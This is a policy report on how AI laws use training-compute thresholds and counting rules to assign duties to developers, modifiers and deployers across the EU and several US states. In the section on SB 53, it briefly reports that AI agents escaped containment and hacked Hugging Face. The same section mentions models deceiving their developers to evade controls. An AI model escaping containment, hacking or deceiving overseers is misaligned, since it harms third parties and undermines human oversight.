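# How simple measures of risk in AI regulation shift the burden among developers, modifiers and deployers

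## Why do AI rules use simple stand-ins for risk, and how can a stand-in move the burden?

Lawmakers who regulate artificial intelligence (AI) want to reduce risk, which Article 3 of the EU's AI Act defines as the probability of a harm combined with its severity. Neither can be measured directly in a new AI model, so lawmakers attach duties to proxies for risk that a company or an official can check, such as the amount of computation used in training, the size of the developer, or whether the public can download the model. The choice of proxy determines which companies must file documents, run tests or defend themselves, and it can also leave some harms that no company is required to prevent. In this report, "burden" covers all of these effects, including the unprevented harms.

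### How a model is made and who handles it

An AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, arranged in a fixed structure. Most parameters are weights, which set how strongly one part of the model influences another, and people often use the two words interchangeably. Training runs data through the model and adjusts the parameters step by step to reduce the model's errors. Developers of large language models start with pre-training on a huge and varied body of text, which gives the model its general abilities. Fine-tuning is later training, usually on much less data, that fits the model to a task or a style of answering. A developer can also use distillation, which trains a smaller "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "parent" to give the student some of the parent's ability at lower cost.

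Training compute is the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP) used to train a model. Each operation is a single calculation on numbers in the format that computers use for fractions and very large values. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, an article in a George Washington University law journal, compares this total to the distance a car has travelled, as opposed to its speed. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) calculates that one Nvidia A100 chip running for a week performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP. A developer would need about 53,000 of those chips for a week to reach 10^25 FLOP, the level above which the AI Act presumes that a model carries systemic risk.

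Several parties are usually involved between a model's first training run and its effect on people. For example, one company develops a language model, and a second fine-tunes it on job applications, which makes the second company a downstream modifier. A third builds the result into software that ranks CVs, an employer uses the software, and an applicant gets no interview. The AI Act calls the first company a provider if it places the model on the market under its own name, whether for payment or free. Placing on the market means first supplying the model in the EU in the course of a commercial activity. The software company is the provider of an AI system, which is the product built around the model. The employer is a deployer, an organisation that uses an AI system in its professional activity. The applicant is an affected person.

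### The EU AI Act in outline

The AI Act entered into force in August 2024. Since 2 August 2025, it has imposed duties on providers of general-purpose AI models, which can competently do a wide range of distinct tasks. These providers must document their models for the authorities and for companies that build on them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of the most advanced models, classed as having systemic risk, must also evaluate them, reduce large-scale risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity. The European Commission, the EU's executive, could not enforce these duties until 2 August 2026, as *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) confirms. By its own account, the Commission can now demand information, ask for access to a model and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide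 turnover. Providers whose models were on the market before August 2025 generally have until August 2027 to comply, according to *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) by the law firm Wilson Sonsini.

The Act sets separate duties for high-risk AI systems, which it identifies by their use, regardless of the computation behind them. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview gives CV-sorting software, exam scoring and credit scoring as examples. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law of July 2026, postponed these duties to December 2027 for the listed uses and to August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*.

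### Why lawmakers fix a simple measure in advance

Legal economists would call the compute line a rule rather than a standard. *Rules versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) separates the two by timing. Lawmakers decide what a rule requires before anyone acts, while a court or official decides what a standard requires afterwards. *General Characteristics of Rules* (Kaplow, 1997) illustrates the difference with water pollution. A rule might list the hazardous substances that nobody may release into the water supply. A standard would forbid the release of hazardous substances and leave a court to decide, after a release, whether the substance was hazardous.

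The rule costs more to write, because somebody has to study the substances first. The standard costs more to follow and enforce, because each company must do its own study or guess what a court will decide, and the court then has to repeat the inquiry. Rules therefore tend to be worth their cost when many people do the same kind of thing. In Kaplow's example, small dry cleaners can hardly work out the environmental effects of their own waste, so it is cheaper for the government to specify the permitted disposal methods once than for every shop to investigate.

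The European Commission relied on much the same reasoning in deciding which models count as general-purpose. The Act's definition requires "significant generality" but gives companies no test for it. In its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), the Commission wanted conditions that the many affected companies would find "simple to check". Its indicative criterion is that a model was trained with more than 10^23 FLOP and can generate language, or can generate images or video from text. The Commission conceded that compute is "an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities" and allowed exceptions in both directions. For example, a model trained only to transcribe speech falls outside the definition however much compute its training used.

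Kaplow's argument from frequency works well for that lower line, which concerns many developers of modest size. It works less well for the systemic-risk line, because few companies train at that scale and a regulator could look at each of them. The better argument for a simple measure there is timing. Under Recital 112, one of the explanatory passages before the Act's articles, a provider should notify the authorities as soon as it knows that a model will cross the line, which can be before training ends. The recital adds that protective measures may be harder to implement once a developer has released a model openly.

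Kaplow treats a rule's precision as a separate choice from whether to use a rule, and points out that tax codes are very detailed rules. A single FLOP figure is a very imprecise rule, and his pollution example shows the problem with imprecision. If a regulator applies one average penalty to a whole group of pollutants, it deters use of the milder ones too much and use of the worst too little. More detail would correct this, but only for companies that find it worthwhile to learn the detail and test what they discharge.

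### The case for compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler wrote the fullest defence of compute thresholds in 2024, when a US executive order, since revoked, also used one. They first argue that more training compute goes with lower loss (the error in a model's predictions). Lower loss tends to go with greater capability, and greater capability with greater risk, because people can put a more capable model to worse uses and will rely on it more. None of these correlations is close, and Heim and Koessler themselves call training compute "a very crude proxy for risk".

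In their view, compute is much easier to use than the other candidates. A developer can calculate its training compute from the model's design or from its use of hardware, and can estimate the figure before training starts, because runs that use thousands of chips are planned in advance. The companies that rent out the chips can check the figure without seeing the developer's data. Cutting compute to stay under the threshold normally produces a weaker model, which partly defeats the purpose of evading the rule. More compute also costs more money. Heim and Koessler put the chip rental for a final training run at roughly $7 million for 10^25 FLOP and $70 million for 10^26, leaving out staff and earlier experiments. A high threshold therefore spares universities and small firms, at least until chips get cheaper.

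They conclude only that crossing the threshold should lead to notification, evaluation and perhaps some precautions that the developer can later drop, and that the evaluation results should decide which lasting safeguards the model needs. The general principle is that the cruder the proxy, the lighter and less permanent the duties attached to it should be. The AI Act is broadly consistent with this principle. Recital 111 describes training compute as only "one of the relevant approximations for model capabilities", and Article 51 directs the Commission to amend the threshold when technology makes that necessary.

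The first link in the chain has changed a lot since 2024. Heim and Koessler recommended counting only pre-training compute, partly because fine-tuning then usually added only about 1% to the total. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) presents pre-training compute as a good example of how a proxy can go wrong, because two other uses of computation have become more important: reinforcement learning, in which a developer trains a model by rewarding good results, and the computation a model uses while answering. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) argues that if a user can raise a model's ability by using more computation when running it, a model below the line may come to match one above it. However, an older model may be unable to make good use of most of the extra computation.

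Researchers disagree about compute thresholds. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) found some authors in favour, some against, and others who would accept them only in combination with closer measures of risk. The newer objections leave the practical advantages of compute largely intact, but they are reasons to think that a compute filter is more likely to miss risky models, which would then never reach the evaluation that follows it.

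### Four kinds of burden and two kinds of error

The most visible burden is compliance work, which includes the documents, tests and security measures listed above. A second is the burden of proof, because a provider that believes its model is harmless despite crossing the systemic-risk line has to supply the evidence. The European Commission holds that the provider's duties continue while officials consider the case. A third is liability, the obligation to pay for damage afterwards, which depends mostly on other laws and is expressly outside the scope of the Commission's guidelines. However, *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* suggests that courts could treat compute as an indication that a harm was foreseeable.

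The remaining kind of burden is harm that nobody was required to prevent, which is easy to overlook because no company enters it in its accounts. For example, postponing the high-risk duties saves the makers of CV-ranking software more than a year of compliance work, while job applicants bear any unfair rejections those duties would have prevented.

Any threshold can catch a safe model or miss a risky one. Four hypothetical developers illustrate who bears the burden in each case. Arden trains a very capable and dangerous model with 5 × 10^25 FLOP. Brill uses 2 × 10^25 FLOP, but its methods are outdated and its model is mediocre and harmless. Corby uses only 10^24 FLOP, but its methods are efficient and its model is about as dangerous as Arden's. Dunster also uses 10^24 FLOP, and its model is harmless.

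With the line at 10^25, the rule mistakenly covers Brill and misses Corby. Brill has to do compliance work and prove its case, its customers may face higher prices, and officials spend time on a file of little value. Missing Corby shifts the burden to whoever its model harms. It also gives Corby an advantage over Arden, since Corby can sell a comparable product without comparable expense. Raising the line to 3 × 10^25 would free Brill but still miss Corby, and lowering it far enough to catch Corby would also catch Dunster.

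Invented figures can illustrate how the costs are distributed. Suppose the extra duties cost €3 million per model and prevent €20 million of expected harm from a dangerous model but none from a harmless one. Suppose also that an accurate assessment of any model costs €1 million. The calculation excludes the ordinary duties, which all four developers owe.

| Rule (costs in € million) | Arden | Brill | Corby | Dunster | Harm to the public | Total |
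|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra duties | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 40 | 40 |
| Duties for all above the line | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 20 | 26 |
| Assessment above the line, duties if dangerous | 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 20 | 25 |
| Assessment of every model, duties if dangerous | 4 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 10 |

Using compute as a first filter, as Heim and Koessler propose, corresponds roughly to the third row. The assessment saves Brill €2 million and makes no difference to Corby. Assessing every model has a much lower total in this example only because there is a single Dunster. Each further harmless small developer adds €1 million to the last row and nothing to the third, so the totals are equal with sixteen Dunsters and the filter is cheaper with more. This is a large part of the case for a filter, since most models are very unlikely to cause large-scale harm. However, each Dunster keeps the €1 million it saves,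 while the €20 million in harm still falls on the people whom Corby's model hurts. The real Act reduces both errors by letting a provider above the line contest its classification and letting the Commission designate a model below it.

### Compared with what?

Whether the compute line shifts burden from Corby to the public depends on which row it is compared with. Compared with no extra duties, it shifts nothing from Corby to the public, which already bore Corby's €20 million of harm. It does add €3 million of work each for Arden and Brill, and it spares the public the €20 million of harm expected from Arden's model. Compared with assessing every model, the line saves Corby €4 million and leaves the public with €20 million of harm. Both descriptions are correct, so an accusation that a rule "redistributes" burden means little unless the accuser names the alternative. Kaplow makes the related,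 more general point that when legal policy is uncertain, any resolution creates winners and losers, including a decision to leave the law as it is.

A shift in burden can also be measured against a draft rule. After a public consultation, the European Commission raised the threshold in its general-purpose criterion because it decided that several models below 10^23 FLOP were unrepresentative, as academic and non-profit groups had trained them purely for research. A small commercial developer whose model fell between the old and new thresholds had a lighter burden than it would have had under the draft, although no binding rule had ever used the old threshold.

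Universal assessment is an attractive baseline because it comes closest to measuring risk itself, but it has costs and the law limits its use. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (2026) explains that EU law requires regulators to follow the principle of proportionality, which means the burden of a measure must not clearly outweigh its benefit. An official would struggle to justify making hundreds of Dunsters pay for evaluations that nearly always find nothing.

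Some shifts are explicit in the law. Under Article 25, a company takes over the provider's duties if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or puts an ordinary system to a high-risk use. The original provider then loses that role for the system. It must still help the new provider, unless it has clearly specified that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one. Companies can anticipate such a transfer and bargain over the price.

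Corby's missing tests are a side effect of the rule, and no article requires anyone to run them. A software company that builds on Corby's model can pay for the tests itself if it knows that Corby never ran them and has enough access to the model to test it. Otherwise, the risk passes down the chain to people who have no contract with any of the companies in it.

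## Which developers does a training-compute threshold catch, and which does it miss?

Arden and Brill, the two hypothetical developers above the AI Act's threshold, would have no duties under California's frontier AI law, because its threshold is ten times higher. Arden used 5 × 10^25 FLOP to train its dangerous model, so it would have the extra duties for systemic-risk models in the EU, but the California law would let it release the same model without filing anything. The level of the threshold therefore matters as much as the choice of compute as the proxy. The models that a fixed threshold catches also change over time, as companies spend more on training and their methods improve.

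### The lines in the legal texts

The 10^26 FLOP threshold entered US policy in October 2023, when President Biden signed Executive Order 14110. Companies training a model above it had to report the model to the federal government, including how they protected its weights and how it performed in safety tests. The threshold was 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. In January 2025, the outgoing administration used 10^26 again to define "controlled models" in an export rule called the AI Diffusion Framework, according to Kumar and Manning's *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025). President Trump revoked the executive order later that month.

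California's legislature used the same figure in Senate Bill 1047 (SB 1047), which it passed in 2024. The bill would have applied to models whose training took more than 10^26 FLOP and cost more than $100 million. Their developers would have had to write a safety protocol, keep the ability to shut the model down and hire outside auditors. *SB 1047* also provided for a Board of Frontier Models and yearly updates to the definition of a covered model. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024 and asked a group of researchers for an alternative approach. Their report became the basis of California's present law, according to A&O Shearman's *California adopts landmark AI law*.

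That law, Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), which Newsom signed in September 2025, defines a "frontier model" as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (text reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). A foundation model is roughly what the EU calls a general-purpose model. Anyone who has trained or started to train such a model is a "frontier developer". A "large frontier developer" also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, counting its affiliates. According to a California Assembly committee analysis, amendments raised this revenue test from $100 million and removed models below the compute threshold from the bill.

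New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act originally used spending on compute as its proxy. The version that the legislature first passed would have applied to developers spending more than $100 million, according to Bloomberg Government's *What Businesses Need to Know About California's AI Safety Law*. New York enacted the law in December 2025 and has since rewritten it to match SB 53. Illinois followed with Senate Bill 315 (SB 315), which its governor signed on 6 July 2026. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* describes the definitions in the three laws as nearly identical. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a think tank, groups the three together as laws based on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. The Illinois law also requires independent outside audits, and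 Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* calls it the first state law to do so.

| Law | Line | What crossing it triggers | Who must comply | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | Presumption of systemic risk, with duties to evaluate the model, reduce risks, report incidents and secure the model | Any provider that places the model on the EU market | In force |
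| Executive Order 14110 | 10^26 FLOP, or 10^23 for mainly biological data | Reports to the federal government on training, security and safety tests | Companies developing such models | Revoked January 2025 |
| California SB 1047 | 10^26 FLOP and a cost above $100 million | Safety protocol, shutdown ability, outside audits | Developers of covered models | Vetoed September 2024 |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 FLOP | Short public report on each model, incident reports | Frontier developers; those with revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework and risk assessments | In force |
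| New York RAISE Act, as amended | 10^26 FLOP | Published safety framework, incident reports | Frontier developers, on California's pattern | Enacted December 2025, amended 2026 |
| Illinois SB 315 | 10^26 FLOP | As in California, plus independent audits | Frontier developers; audits only for large ones | In force from 1 January 2027 |

The EU combines the lowest compute threshold for general-purpose models with the heaviest duties still in force. Heim and Koessler estimate that renting chips for a training run at the EU threshold costs about a tenth as much as for one at the American threshold, so the EU's extra duties can reach much smaller companies. The American laws come closer to the principle that a crude proxy for risk should carry light duties. According to the California Assembly analysis, SB 53 requires developers to explain whether and how they assess and manage catastrophic risk.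 It sets no particular safety standard, and a frontier developer with modest revenue publishes little beyond a contact address and the model's release date, supported languages, output types and intended uses.

### More followers cross the line each year

In April 2025, about 30 publicly available models had been trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, and two of them with more than 10^26. Kumar and Manning forecast that between 103 and 306 models will exceed the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, with a median of 165. For 10^26 FLOP, they forecast between 45 and 148 models, with a median of 81. Both ranges are 90% confidence intervals.

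Kumar and Manning forecast the whole industry's computation and then divided it among models. Historical data implied that the total grows 6.3-fold a year, while a more detailed outside analysis estimated 3.4-fold. They gave the lower rate three times the weight, which produced a median of about 4.1. They assumed developers would use 40% of this computation to train models for release in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in the following two years. The largest single training run would take between 5% and 50% of each year's training total. They spread the rest over models of different sizes in the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023, using a simulation that drew individual models at random until it had used up each size band's share.

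Historically, the models in each tenfold band of training compute have together used roughly ten times as much compute as those in the band below. Since each model in the higher band also uses about ten times as much, every band holds a similar number of models, and the forecast puts about 15 new ones a year in the top band. The number of models above a fixed threshold grows at an increasing rate because, as the largest run grows, more bands fit between it and the threshold, and each band adds about 15 models a year. A threshold that stayed at a tenth of the largest run would keep catching 14 to 16 models a year at the median. Most of the growth in coverage under a fixed threshold therefore consists of models well behind the leaders.

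Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) reached a similar conclusion by a different method. Epoch, a research group that tracks AI trends, projected investment in the largest training run, hardware prices and the number of notable models released each year. It expected about 30 models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027 and 235 by 2030. The 2030 figure would be 61 if investment levelled off after the clusters already under construction, and 528 in an investment boom. The agreement between the two forecasts is weaker evidence than it seems, because both use Epoch's database of notable models. The database also gives some reason for caution about smooth trends, since its largest model of 2024, GPT-4o at an estimated 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, was smaller than its largest of 2023, Google's Gemini Ultra at 5 × 10^25.

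Neither forecast counts the companies that would owe duties. Kumar and Manning point out, for example, that the EU would not regulate a model offered only in China, and that some image and video generators may not count as general-purpose. But their figures also leave out companies that modify someone else's model and may take on duties as a result. The database also misses many models far below the frontier, so the count of models above a threshold that has fallen far behind the frontier is probably too low.

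A developer that reaches the threshold years after the leaders still faces the full duty. Suppose Brill trains its mediocre model in 2028. By then many companies will have released better ones, and Brill's will add very little to the risk the public already faces. It will still start with the same presumption of systemic risk that applied to the best models in the world when the EU adopted the threshold. Officials will also have to divide their attention among many more cases. Kumar and Manning warn that a government that underestimates how many models will cross the threshold may fail to build the capacity it needs to implement its own rules.

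### Better methods let capable models pass underneath

At the same time, better training methods work in the opposite direction by letting developers reach the same level of ability with less computation. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025), Ho and colleagues estimated that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, a level of ability that takes 10^26 FLOP today would take about 1.7 × 10^25 in a year and 2.8 × 10^24 in two. A capability that only models above California's threshold have today would be achievable below the EU's threshold in about 15 months.

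The delay depends on how far above the threshold the first model was. Suppose a leading company reaches a dangerous new ability with 5 × 10^26 FLOP. At the sixfold annual rate, another company could match it with less than 10^26 after about 11 months, and with less than 10^25 after about 26 months. The first company will have reported on its model under all the laws in force. A company that matches the ability a year later with less than 10^26 FLOP has nothing to file in California, New York or Illinois, even though its model is just as dangerous.

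The sixfold figure is an average, so the dates above are not predictions for any particular model. It also describes the compute needed to match an existing level of capability, whereas leading companies mostly use better methods to build more capable models with the same compute. A fixed threshold therefore corresponds to increasingly capable models over time. At this rate, a model trained with 10^25 FLOP in late 2028 would be about as capable as one trained with 3.6 × 10^26 FLOP in late 2026, which is well above the threshold in all three states.

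Even some frontier models now fall below the threshold. On 4 December 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 took less than 10^26 operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. He attributes most of the recent growth in capability to better algorithms, though he still regards compute as perhaps the most important resource in AI research.

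SB 53 counts the compute used for reinforcement learning, and this figure includes it, according to a clarification by Sam McCandlish of Anthropic that backslashN (2026) relayed on the forum LessWrong in *backslashN's Shortform*. The same post quotes Anthropic as saying it used "considerably less" than 10^26 in many cases. Vladimir Nesov replied that the statement is consistent with the company's largest models, such as Claude Fable, having used more. That is an outsider's guess, but it fits the word "most". If it is right, Anthropic is a useful test of how the law treats a company with models on both sides of the threshold.

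Kaplan also wrote that public estimates of the compute behind Claude models have typically been too high. Epoch's database relies on such estimates where developers publish no figure. If outsiders have also overestimated other companies' compute, fewer models have passed 10^26 than the forecasts assume.

### What SB 53 requires when a leading model is under the line

SB 53 attaches some duties to a company and others to a model, but the definitions narrow the difference. A company becomes a frontier developer when it trains or begins to train a frontier model. The definition refers to a person who "has trained" such a model and sets no end date for the status, so a single run above 10^26 operations seems to make it permanent. However, almost every duty that follows from the status concerns the company's *frontier models*, which include only the models above that threshold.

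| Duty in SB 53 | Who owes it | Does it reach the company's models under 10^26? |
|---|---|---|
| Public report when releasing a model | Every frontier developer | No |
| Summary of catastrophic-risk assessments in that report | Large frontier developers | No |
| Published safety framework, reviewed every year | Large frontier developers | The company must have one, but it need only apply to models above the line |
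| Regular summaries, by default every three months, of risks from internal use | Large frontier developers | No |
| Report of a critical safety incident within 15 days | Every frontier developer | No; the law encourages such a report |
| Ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk | Every frontier developer | Hardly, because the law defines catastrophic risk by reference to frontier models |

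A large company might have one model trained with 3 × 10^26 FLOP and a newer, equally capable one trained with 8 × 10^25. It must publish its risk assessments for the older model, tell the state about the risks of using that model internally, and report serious incidents involving it. It may release the newer model without a report. If the newer model then causes a catastrophe, the company does not have to give the details to the Office of Emergency Services, the state agency that receives incident reports. A company whose models all stay under the threshold is not a frontier developer, so it does not need a framework either.

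SB 53's duty to publish covers a "substantially modified version" of an existing frontier model, so a company cannot avoid it by updating a model that is already above the threshold. If a smaller model is made from a larger one, the counting rules determine whether its total includes any of the larger model's training computation, and those rules also have gaps. A company can voluntarily publish the same information about a model below the threshold, and the legislature noted in SB 53 that the major developers were already publishing safety frameworks before the law required it. But the legislature made reporting mandatory because it found that voluntary reporting was not consistent enough to protect the public. For models below the threshold, the public still relies on voluntary reporting.

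SB 53 also applies a harm test to incident reports, in addition to its compute threshold. In 2026, AI agents belonging to OpenAI broke out of their containment and hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reported that the state concluded the hack did not meet the law's reporting threshold. The harm test alone could explain that result. For most kinds of incident, SB 53 requires death, injury or the materialization of a catastrophic risk, which means more than 50 people killed or seriously hurt, or more than $1 billion in damage. A model that deceives its own developer to get around controls can also count, but only if this materially increases the risk of a catastrophe. A serious hack with no casualties and moderate losses can therefore fall outside the law even when the model is above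 the compute threshold.

The EU is better placed for now. A frontier model trained with between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP falls outside all three state laws but still carries the full duties of a systemic-risk model in the EU. A lower threshold only delays the problem, though, and some developers may already be close to it.

### The criticism and the replies

Sara Hooker, then head of the research laboratory Cohere For AI, made the main scientific case against training-compute thresholds in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She argued that the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and changes quickly. Smaller models were already outperforming larger, older ones because developers had better data and better ways of refining models after initial training. Governments that set a threshold are predicting the scale at which dangerous abilities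 will appear, and she thought such predictions had a poor record. If governments use compute at all, she recommended that they adjust the threshold as the field changes and combine it with other measures of risk.

Newsom raised similar objections in his September 2024 veto message for SB 1047. He warned that a law aimed at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a "false sense of security", since smaller, specialised models such as Corby's might prove equally dangerous or more so. He also complained that the bill would apply strict standards to even the most basic uses of a large system, which is the objection to catching Brill.

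A year later he signed SB 53, which uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations. The duties had changed far more than the proxy. The developer of a harmless model above the threshold now has to do some paperwork, whereas SB 1047 would have required audits and a means of shutdown. This partly answers his second complaint, but not his first, that the threshold misses dangerous smaller models. The legislature wrote into SB 53 that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in future and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time". It also stated that it wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies. It therefore knew that the threshold might miss Corby and accepted that risk for the time being.

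Defenders of compute thresholds have a stronger argument than reduced paperwork. Pilz, Heim and Brown argued in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) that the companies with the most compute will usually discover a dangerous new ability first, because they can apply every improvement in method at a larger scale. Others will reach the ability later, with less compute. On this view, a threshold that catches only the leaders is still useful because their reports warn everyone else and give governments some time to prepare before the ability spreads.

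Anthropic's disclosure weakens this argument without refuting it. The argument still works if the company's largest model was the first to reach each dangerous ability and was above the 10^26 threshold. It fails wherever a smaller model below the threshold got there first, and Kaplan's statement that some models below the threshold advanced the frontier suggests that this can happen. SB 53 would then produce no evidence when evidence is most useful, which is a serious weakness in a law that, according to *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman et al., 2026), aims to generate evidence about AI risks for later policy. Hooker's prediction about efficiency looks much stronger than it did in 2024.

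Several critics accept a threshold and object only to its being fixed. Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* approves of SB 53's light touch but argues that a static definition will miss efficient new models and keep flagging old ones. The title of the Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026) states the same conclusion. California's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027, and every year after that, whether to update the definitions. According to its *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page, the department has to consider whether a company can tell early and simply that the law covers it, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. Earliness and simplicity favour compute, but outside verification has become harder now that Anthropic has described public estimates of its own models' training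 compute as too high.

In November 2026, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) announced California's next steps towards mandatory safety standards and oversight, which makes the definition of a frontier model more important. If those standards use the present definition, they will miss the same models as the reporting duties do.

Lowering the threshold is the obvious fix, and it became a federal issue in October 2026, when Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The bill's threshold of 10^25 FLOP was disputed. On Kumar and Manning's medians, a threshold of 10^25 would cover about 84 more models by the end of 2028 than one of 10^26, and it would reach companies with roughly a tenth of the training budget. It would also cover any frontier models that now fall between the two figures. If efficiency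 improves sixfold each year, a tenfold cut offsets about 15 months of progress. Lawmakers would then have to lower the threshold again, which would cover still more of the companies behind the frontier.

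## How are parameters and training compute counted, and whom do the counting rules spare?

Which developers a compute threshold covers depends on where it is set and what counts toward the total. The European Commission published detailed counting rules in an annex to its July 2025 guidelines. Developers use them to check whether a model exceeds 10^23 FLOP, above which the Commission generally treats it as general-purpose, or 10^25 FLOP, the EU's threshold for systemic-risk models.

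### From a billion parameters to 10^23 FLOP

The lower threshold started as a count of parameters. Recital 98 of the AI Act states that a model displays significant generality if it has at least a billion parameters and its developer trained it on a large amount of data using self-supervision, in which a model learns from unlabelled data, for example by predicting the next word of a text. The recital does not specify how much data counts as large. The European Commission settled on training compute because it combines the number of parameters and the quantity of data in one figure that a developer can estimate fairly easily.

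For many language models, the guidelines offer a short formula:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a word or part of a word. The 6 is the approximate number of operations that training requires per parameter for each token. Making a prediction takes roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter, and working out how to correct the parameters takes about four more operations. A model with a billion parameters needs about 6 billion operations per token and reaches 10^23 FLOP after about 17 trillion tokens. The formula works for "dense" models, which use all their parameters on every token. Developers of models that use only some of their parameters at a time have to count the operations directly or work from their chip usage.

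Because the amount of training data now matters as much as model size, the compute threshold covers some models that the recital's parameter count would exclude, and excludes some that it would cover. The Commission based the threshold on eight real models, which it does not name. One has only 600 million parameters, but its developer trained it on 36 trillion tokens, so its training compute is 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP, above the threshold. Another has 3.8 billion parameters but only 3.3 trillion training tokens, so it falls below the threshold at 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP.

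### How the line moved in 2025

The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, proposed a threshold of 10^22 FLOP in April 2025. A billion-parameter model would have reached it after training on about 1.7 trillion tokens. The AI Office's *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines* justified the figure with four reference models, three of which took less than 10^23 FLOP to train. In the final guidelines, the Commission added six language models that all took more than 10^23 FLOP and removed the two smallest reference models, at 3 × 10^21 and 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Footnote 4 explains that the Commission considered these two research models unrepresentative.

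| | April 2025 draft | July 2025 guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| Compute line | 10^22 FLOP | 10^23 FLOP |
| Reference models | Four, three of them below 10^23 | Eight, one of them below 10^23 |
| What the model must generate | Text or images | Language as text or speech, or images or video from text |
| Effect of the line | A presumption that the provider can rebut | An "indicative criterion" with exceptions in both directions |
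| Model trained only on code | The provider may be able to rebut the presumption | Code counts as text, and the example is gone |
| Accuracy of the count | Approximations that change the result by less than 5% are presumed valid | Overall error of up to 30% |
| Large later changes by the same provider | Can create a distinct model | Always part of the same model |
| Parent's training in distillation | Not mentioned | Excluded |

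The law firm Orrick's comparison, *EU Commission* (2025), also notes that the final text no longer mentions a presumption at the lower threshold. The change is smaller than it sounds, since a developer above that threshold still needs a reason to think its model is an exception.

The academics and non-profits who train such models probably gained least from the change, because the Act's duties only apply to models supplied in the course of a commercial activity, so many research models were never likely to be covered. The higher threshold exempts any company whose model falls between 10^22 and 10^23 FLOP, whatever its purpose, from the ordinary duties on documentation, copyright and training data. Businesses that build on its model then have to find out for themselves what the model can and cannot do, and copyright holders lose a way of learning whether the developer used their work.

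Some developers in that range have accepted the duties anyway. *EngGPT2* (2026) reports a calculated 5.7 × 10^22 FLOP of training compute for a language model. The draft would have presumed this model to be general-purpose, but it does not meet the final criterion. Its developers still classify it as general-purpose, which the guidelines allow if a smaller model is capable of a wide range of tasks.

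Even the higher threshold of 10^23 FLOP covers far more developers than the systemic-risk threshold does. When the guidelines came out, Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models trained with that much compute or more, according to The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*. Another 126, more than a third of all the candidates, might have crossed the threshold, but outsiders could not be sure.

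### What goes into the total

The annex defines training compute in two ways. For the 10^23 threshold, a developer counts only the computation that directly contributes to updating the model's parameters. For the 10^25 threshold, it counts cumulative compute, which generally includes all computation that contributed to the model's capabilities.

| Computation | Counts towards 10^23? | Counts towards 10^25? |
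|---|---|---|
| Updating the model's own parameters, including in fine-tuning | Yes | Yes |
| Generating private synthetic data, including discarded samples | No | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | No | No |
| Earlier training of weights that the developer merges or starts from | Unclear | Yes |
| Training the parent model in distillation | No | No |
| Training reward models, which score a model's answers during reinforcement learning | No | No |
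| Evaluations and safety tests | No | No |
| Exploratory research and failed experiments | No | No |

Synthetic data is training material that a model has generated. If a developer generates 100 private samples and trains on the best ten, its cumulative total has to include the computation behind all 100, because the developer needed them all to find the ten. The lower line uses a narrower definition, which can be decisive for a small developer. Suppose a company uses 8 × 10^22 FLOP to update its model and 4 × 10^22 to generate private data for it. Its cumulative total is 1.2 × 10^23, but only the 8 × 10^22 counts towards the lower line, so the company stays below it.

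The Commission excludes the compute used to generate public synthetic data because developers may be unable to distinguish that data from other public data. As a side effect, a company can lower its count by publishing the data it generated. Publishing also gives everyone else the data, so a company with a commercial advantage to protect would rarely do it just to cut 10^23 or 10^24 FLOP from its count.

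The exclusion of evaluations is the easiest to defend, because a developer close to the threshold would otherwise have a reason to run fewer safety tests. Excluding exploratory research is harder to defend, although counting it would be difficult because one experiment can contribute to many later models. A leading laboratory can use a lot of compute to discover a more efficient training method and then count only the smaller training run. Brill, the hypothetical developer with outdated methods, has no such research, so it needs more compute to produce a mediocre model, and all of that compute counts. Excluding research therefore tends to spare companies that do a lot of it, and these companies often have the most capable models.

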